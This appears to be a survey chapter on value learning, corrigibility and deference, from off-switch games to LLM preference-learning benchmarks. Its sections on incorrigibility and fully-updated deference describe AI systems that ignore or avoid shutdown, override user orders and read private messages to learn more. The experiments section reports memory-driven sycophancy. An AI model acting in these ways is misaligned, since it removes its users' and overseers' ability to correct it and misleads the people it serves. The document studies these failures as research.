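Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that chooses its own actions cautiously, whereas a guardrail only rejects actions that another system proposes. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. It sometimes hands a decision to a mentor, but the probability of doing so approaches zero, and the value of its own policy comes to match or exceed that of the mentor's.

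Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before, such as the assistant declining an operation. If E is such an event, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior of the true world-model. The number c is the ratio of the prior of a pessimistic twin to w. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, and from then on it gives no reward at all.

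Until E happens, observations cannot distinguish the twin from the truth, so the twin's posterior stays at c times that of the truth. The supermartingale argument shows that neither posterior is likely to fall far. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore includes the twin among the models it considers, and any policy that immediately causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses another policy, or hands the decision to the mentor if every policy has that worst case. With w at 0.1 and c at 0.01, keeping the chance of failure to 5% requires a β of 0.99995.

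Leike's dogmatic prior used similar twins to show how an agent could become stuck. Here the twins protect the user, even from disasters the designer never thought to describe. But this pessimism restrains useful actions that have not been taken before as much as harmful ones. An assistant that has never declined a sales webinar may leave it to the user to decline one first. Once she has declined a routine check-up, the theorem no longer covers the broader event "declining a medical appointment", though it still covers "declining an operation".

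The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The theorem requires a countable class that contains both the true world-model and the twins. It also assumes that the agent observes its true rewards, but a user's choices don't identify her reward function. Cohen and Hutter give no efficient algorithm for a rich class and no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

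### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

If the user is available, the assistant can learn from her decision to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot is considering an action, and it can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

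Suppose the assistant is considering whether to clear its user's Thursday so that she can visit a client. It believes the change is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping has a value of 0. If the assistant defers to a user who knows what she wants, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

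Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The theorem resembles the result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If p is the probability that the plan is good, deferring is worth 20(1 − p) more than acting and 10p more than stopping. At p = 0.99, deferring is worth only 0.2 more than acting. At p = 1, the gain is zero, whether or not the belief is correct. If the assistant is certain that the user wants to go but she doesn't, it expects 10 from either acting or asking. Even a slight disadvantage to asking then makes it act, and she loses 20.

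A fallible user gives an overconfident assistant a further reason to ignore her. Suppose she taps the wrong button one time in ten. At p = 0.6, deferring is still worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. But once p exceeds 18/19, or about 95%, acting without her has the higher expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

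σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her overruling had nothing to do with the value. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain of what it should do and the toddler's decisions are poor evidence, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

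A designer could make the assistant more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it defers more. But the assistant would then serve the user less well, and in simulations the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

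The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the human and the AI see different evidence. Suppose that only the assistant has read the hospital's email saying that this slot is the last one. If the user then says no, her answer may reflect her missing information more than her preferences.

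### When the model behind the deference is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns the person's preferences from them. In their basic model, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better for the person on average than one that always obeys, provided the robot's assumptions are correct and the person is not perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

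The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the assistant scores meeting times only by how late they are. Nine, ten and eleven o'clock are free, and the user tells it to book ten because she takes her child to school at nine and likes to be free before lunch. Eleven scores highest if the assistant favors later times, and nine does if it favors earlier ones. No preference it can represent makes ten the best choice, so it treats her order as a mistake.

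In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what the user cares about should therefore include more features.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, then checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action if it had fitted its model to that order alone. If it would often have chosen a different action, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others.

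*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers errors that such a test may not catch. In its first example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot treat a large loss as a large gain. The error matters in half of those cases, and the robot then makes the person lose 50 points, whatever she orders. These cases lower her expected result by 2.5 points, and she can gain at most 2, so she loses on average.

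Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot still expects a gain from continuing. If its code forces it to obey, the person can secure an average of 0.9 points, but a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. A compensating reward meant to make the robot indifferent fails if avoiding the command has even a small benefit.

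The theorems about deference don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey adds a case in which Milli and colleagues' test fails. Suppose the assistant's software has a single action, "decline", for both bare refusals and refusals that propose another time. The user always proposes another time. The assistant predicts "decline" perfectly and passes the test, then starts sending bare refusals.

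*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether a robot's willingness to ignore a shutdown command is desirable or a flaw. Overruling the person can help her if the robot's model is right and harm her if it is wrong, and the posterior alone doesn't show whether the model is right. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system has large errors.

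*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a similar separation. It proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it can tamper with its rewards or shut down. It therefore gives safety objectives strict priority over the task.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Deference based on uncertainty may also end when the uncertainty does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection, which MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised in response to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. An AI that defers because it is unsure what people want has a reason to find out. Once it has learned all it can from observing them, their attempts to stop it give it no new information, so it has no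 further reason to defer.

If no observation can reduce the uncertainty that remains, the AI acts on the average. An AI that foresees this may also resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act. In the client visit example, the assistant might be able to learn what the user wants by reading her private messages. Acting only if the visit was good for her would then be worth 6 on average, while deferring to a user who taps the wrong button one time in ten is worth only 4.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information, and they note that with other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide.

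A defender of the approach could reply that an assistant that has correctly learned everything no longer needs correction. That is true if its model class contains the user's real values and the evidence identifies them, so the objection matters most when either condition fails. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Similarly, a scheduling assistant might be unsure whether its user prefers mornings or afternoons, but certain that she wants a full calendar. It would ask her about times and keep filling the calendar. A richer model class would help, but unless it included the user's actual values, the assistant could still become certain of something false.

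### Noticing that no model fits

A system can also try to detect that all of its models are wrong. In 2018, robotics researchers at Berkeley found a way to do this with the usual model of noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(λ × value of the action).

When λ is zero, the person acts at random, and when it is very large, she almost always takes the best action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats λ as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every movement. Before then, researchers had usually treated λ as a fixed measure of how rational people are.

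In their example, a small drone shares a room with a person walking to a known spot. The drone flies at up to 0.25 metres a second and she walks at about 1, so it has to start moving out of her way early. If she steps around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, her path looks irrational under its model. The estimate of λ falls, the predictions spread out, and the drone keeps further away. It accepts only plans with a predicted collision risk of at most 1%. The calculation is fast because about ten possible values of λ are enough. Older observations gradually lose weight in case the model starts to fit again.

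For the scheduling assistant, suppose that the user gives the predicted answer 95% of the time if the model fits and 50% of the time if it doesn't, and that the model is initially as likely to fit as not. Each surprising answer divides the odds that the model fits by ten. After three in a row, the odds are 1 to 1,000, and it takes 11 correct predictions to bring them back to even. Allowing for the possibility that no model fits would also have helped the assistant that became certain that a user who accepts 60% of requests accepts 90%. A third candidate model, in which the user answers by tossing a coin, is closer to the truth than the 90% or 20% candidates, so the posterior would have settled on it.

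This method doesn't need the class to include a correct model, only a fallback vague enough to cover behaviour the other models can't explain. But the calculated collision risk is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. A drone can stay away from the person when its confidence falls, but an assistant with an hour to answer the hospital may have no similarly safe option.

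The group then extended the idea from predicting movements to learning what people want. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) study a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. If a person pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body, but the robot can't represent that preference, an ordinary learner changes its estimate of some other preference that she never meant to correct. Their robot instead learns little from a push that none of the preferences it can represent explains well.

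*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, extends this method to full demonstrations of a task. The robot keeps a joint probability over her preferences and λ. Low values of λ for every candidate suggest that the class lacks something she cares about. The Berkeley work is still a reference point for more recent research, including *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

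Bobu and colleagues point out that errors in a rich class can be hard to detect. The more candidates a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them roughly explains any single push, so the robot mistakes a missing preference for a slightly clumsy movement. The robot may need many varied corrections before no candidate can explain them all. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features. A richer class is more likely to contain what the user cares about, but if it doesn't, the assistant will take longer to notice.

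Low confidence also reveals errors only if they affect predictions. An assistant that wrongly scored the director's early calls highly would become more confident with every call the employee accepted.

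## How learned models of people perform in experiments

Posterior consistency means that a Bayesian learner will approach the truth if its hypothesis class contains the true model and the evidence favours it. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task that nearly meets these conditions and tested whether language models learn in it.

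A simulated user repeatedly chooses one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, price and number of stops. For each feature she has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the model recommends a flight and then sees which one she chose. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

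An exact Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The language models improved much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Seven of the eight models gained at most seven percentage points, and extending the interaction to 30 rounds didn't help meaningfully. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users went from 39% to 47%.

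The models therefore fell short because they didn't update on the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, not because the hypothesis class or the data were inadequate. Such updating is one premise of the argument that value learners converge by design. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason in words would do.

### Teaching a model to update

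The researchers then trained three smaller models on example interactions. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it copied the Bayesian assistant's guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds with simulated users.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
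|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model may learn more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from an all-knowing assistant's answers because no assistant could know the correct answer in the first round. Imitating those answers teaches the model to be confident before it has any evidence, but by imitating the guesses it can learn to adjust as evidence arrives. The skill also transferred to a simulated shop, where Gemma's accuracy at recommending real products rose from 54% to 73% without further training.

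Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences and then chose from five sets of flights. The trained models still improved from round to round. The untrained ones did well from early on, probably because most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve. After five rounds, the trained models and the Bayesian assistant were less accurate than they had been with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

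The models trained on Bayesian guesses did better with real people than the exact Bayesian assistant they had imitated. We would expect this from misspecification, because the Bayesian assistant assumes that users always choose according to their preferences. One inattentive choice can therefore lead it to rule out a user's true preferences. Exact updating is the best policy only for users who fit its assumptions.

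A model can make good recommendations without having formed the right beliefs about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined both the recommendations and the internal beliefs of the trained Gemma models, again with simulated users. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers 69%. Using probes, which are simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, they recovered approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. The beliefs recovered from the model trained on Bayesian guesses were closer to the Bayesian assistant's.

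The model trained on correct answers also failed to use all the information about the user that its internal beliefs contained. When the researchers replaced those beliefs with the other model's, its recommendations improved, but not to the other model's level. A user model can thus become more accurate without an equal improvement in behaviour, much as ChatGPT was better at recalling facts than at following preferences.

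### Preferences that change over months

The flight users' preferences never change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but doesn't state the new preference. Each user's conversation history covers six months and averages about 4,300 turns. A model then has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the old one.

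The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, although low scores are more likely because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. For every model, more than a quarter of errors fell on the outdated preference, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

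The models could find what the user had said, but didn't work out that it no longer applied. Two of the newest models did no better when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations, and systems that retrieve selected passages or keep a separate memory didn't help either. Adding a single sentence that stated the change raised the two models' accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

But some of these errors may be reasonable. To decide how often events should change preferences in the simulation, the researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events had no such effect, so an assistant that hears only about a new job has some reason to keep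 the old preference. Even if it suspects a change, the event may not reveal which new preference the simulation has assigned. Later conversations provide that information for only some questions.

Other benchmarks cover longer periods or a wider range of behaviour. *DynamicMem* (2026) simulates 15 months of app activity for each user and distinguishes habits, preferences that drift gradually, and facts that change with life events. *HORIZON* (2026), which tests predictions about behaviour outside the laboratory, asks language models to summarise a user's future interests and matches the summaries to items in a catalogue. When more predictions are allowed, they include more of the items the user later chooses, but most of the predictions are still irrelevant.

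### Memory and agreement with the user

A more detailed user model can also make an assistant's advice worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 American college students who talked to a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then had five language models answer requests for personal advice, with and without a participant's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them. They used another language model to check whether each answer contained any criticism of the person asking.

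Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when given synthetic conversations that weren't from any participant, so at least some of the agreement does not come from learning about a particular user.

Political explanations showed a clearer link to the user model. Participants themselves rated how much each explanation reflected their views. Explanations moved towards a participant's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views accurately. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

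If the scheduling assistant's profile correctly records that the user dislikes hearing she is overcommitted, the danger is that the assistant might stop telling her. Jain and colleagues measured the models' answers, not the participants' later opinions, so their results don't show whether this kind of agreement changes people, which is possible under the theory of influenceable preferences.

### Assistants for biased users

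Researchers who model human error explicitly have mostly tested their assistants on simulated users. An early example is *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), which describes an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decision to the user. It infers her goals and biases together from how she responds. In one task, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

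In a second task, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make, and tended to over- or underestimate demand. Unassisted managers earned an average reward of 123.7, and those with the advising assistant earned 185.5. A system that watched the manager for a while and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over with full knowledge of the manager's goals earned 187.6.

Advice did well partly because users could ignore it when it was bad. This mattered in the day-trip task because the assistant's list of candidate goals didn't cover every possibility. Late in an episode, all the systems that learned goals were confident but inaccurate, which is how a Bayesian learner behaves when the truth isn't among the hypotheses it considers. But the simulated users responded to advice exactly as the assistant's model allowed for. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test a user whose way of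 deciding was missing from the model, and they note that some biases could make people follow bad advice.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, inferred how forgetful a simulated user was. The user has to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and walk to the matching object elsewhere. At each step, the user has a fixed probability θ of forgetting what they saw. A user with perfect memory looks once, one with a θ of 0.7 goes back to check, and one who forgets immediately guesses without looking.

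The observer considers 11 values of θ from 0 to 1 and updates their probabilities after each move. In one run with a true value of 0.4, it could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both produce similar behaviour, but settled on 0.4 within 100 steps. Across all values, the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant using these estimates learned not to intervene with users who had good memories, to remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful users where to go.

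This convergence happened under favourable conditions. The true θ was always among the candidates, and the observer knew the maze, the user's goal and how her memory fails. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise, because the goal is fixed and only the planner is unknown. If a real user went back to the first room because she enjoyed the walk, the same observer would conclude that she was forgetful. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

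### Harm during value learning

Most of these experiments measure how good a model is after learning. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* also counts the harm done during learning. A simulated learner has 1,000 turns. On each turn, it picks one of several described actions, such as collecting illegal items from the post office, and receives a noisy version of a moral score based on ratings by real people. Any action scoring below 50 out of 100 counts as harmful. The learner uses a table of similarities between actions to generalise from one score to others.

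The researchers first used invented scores and corrupted the table. The more they corrupted it, the more harmful actions the learner took. For one type of learner, the rank correlation between the table's accuracy and the number of harmful actions was −0.75. Beyond a certain level of corruption, the learner did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity. They then used the real ratings, with tables taken from a range of language models. Learners whose tables were closer to people's own similarity judgements took fewer harmful actions, both while learning and when choosing among actions they had never tried.

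The result matters for the guarantees for learners that ask for help, because Plaut and colleagues assume that similar requests carry similar risks. A poor measure of similarity can be worse than none. But the experiment counts mild and disastrous harms alike, and the learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it.

Nine large language models that chose actions directly made very few harmful choices. The worst averaged 2.9 per run and most averaged fewer than one, presumably because their developers had already trained them on moral judgements. The researchers also tested a wider set of ten values, averaging each action's score over 20 raters. Human-like similarity helped the learner with most of these values, but it made no significant difference to predicting how difficult people would find new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.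 If so, the average score may not match any one person's view.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model trained on many raters' comparisons usually gives each option one score. Developers fit the scores with the noisy-rationality formula, which predicts how often raters prefer one option to another from the difference between the two options' scores. This treats all the raters as one noisy person. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or what goal they have in mind. They showed that with hidden context, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, an option's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives.

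If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An option's predicted number of wins rises with its score, so an option with more wins than another must also have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of users would most like their assistant to decline evening calls, then to ask them, and last to accept. The other 40% would most like it to ask, then to accept, and last to decline. "Ask" beats "decline" for 40% of users and "accept" for all of them, an average of 70%. "Decline" beats each alternative for 60% of users, and "accept" averages 20%. The reward model therefore ranks "ask" first, "decline" second and "accept" last, an order that no user holds.

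More data would only increase the model's confidence in this order. The order also depends on which options the raters compare. Without "accept", "decline" would come first, because 60% of users prefer it to "ask". Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates disagreement, and a cautious system can then avoid options that some people would score very low.

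*The Sign Estimator*, a 2025 paper, keeps the single score but changes how the model learns it. The standard fit matches the size of each majority, so it treats a split between two groups with firm opposing views the same as one rater's hesitation. The sign estimator is fitted only to predict which option wins each comparison. This recovers the ranking by average utility if the majority in every pair prefers the option with higher average utility, as happens when individual differences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulated population, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

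Without the symmetry, the sign estimator can rank an option first even if it is worse on average. Suppose that, compared with being asked, automatic declining is worth 1 to each of the 60% and −5 to each of the others, because they miss important calls. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, but the sign estimator would still rank declining first because the majority prefers it. In this example, the standard fit ranks "ask" first, but only because "accept" was among the options. If people always pick what they prefer, their comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it, so no method can recover the average from comparisons without a further assumption.

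### The cost of agreeing on everything

People could instead discuss their objectives until they agree. In 2025, Aran Nayebi analysed how much communication this takes when N parties, including people and AI systems, have to agree on M objectives. They agree if, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proved that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

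M × N² × log(1/ε).

If the objectives and the tolerance stay fixed, increasing the number of parties, N, from 10 to 100 multiplies this lower bound by 100. For one user and her assistant, N is 2, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives.

The bound holds even for parties with unlimited computing power who reason perfectly, so better reasoning can't lower it. Nayebi also describes procedures that do reach agreement, so the bound only limits how fast the parties can agree. But the setting is highly idealised. The parties report their expectations honestly and update them rationally, and each objective is a fixed function that they can all evaluate. The bound also relies on objectives and starting beliefs chosen to make agreement hard. Real colleagues may start much closer to agreement, and they rarely need to agree on every objective to schedule a meeting. Nayebi concludes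 that people should choose a smaller set of objectives to agree on.

### How far to trust simulated users

A great advantage of simulated users is that the researcher knows what they want, so Qiu and colleagues could measure exactly how far a model was from a simulated user's preferences. With real people, they had only stated preferences and actual choices, and where these conflicted, they couldn't tell from the data which was right.

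Experimenters who simulate a user settle some of the hardest questions in advance, because they program the user with one reward function and one way of making mistakes. If the class of user models the assistant considers contains both, success shows that its method of inference works, but not that any real person fits the class. None of these experiments tests whether a system can separate a person's values from her biases when both are unknown and the possibilities are unrestricted.

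Failures with simulated users are more informative, though they don't fully carry over to real people either. The untrained models also failed to learn from real people's flight choices, but their accuracy was no longer low, because real preferences were easier to guess. In *HorizonBench*, language models wrote both the conversations and the new preferences, so a model's score depends partly on whether its assumptions about how a new job changes someone match those of the models that wrote the benchmark.

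These experiments can't test for several of the failures described in theory. A finite experiment can't show that a learner would never converge, so a model that stalls after five rounds isn't an example of Gold's theorem. The flight users don't choose flights they dislike in order to steer the assistant, and the assistant's recommendations don't change their tastes, so the experiment doesn't test strategic users or retraining on behaviour that a model has shaped.

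Researchers would need much larger tests to rule out serious but rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant wrongly declines fewer than one in a thousand of the medical appointments its user would keep, they would need to observe about 3,000 independent appointments without an error. No single user has that many, so they would have to use data from many people, whose reasons for keeping an appointment may differ from that user's.
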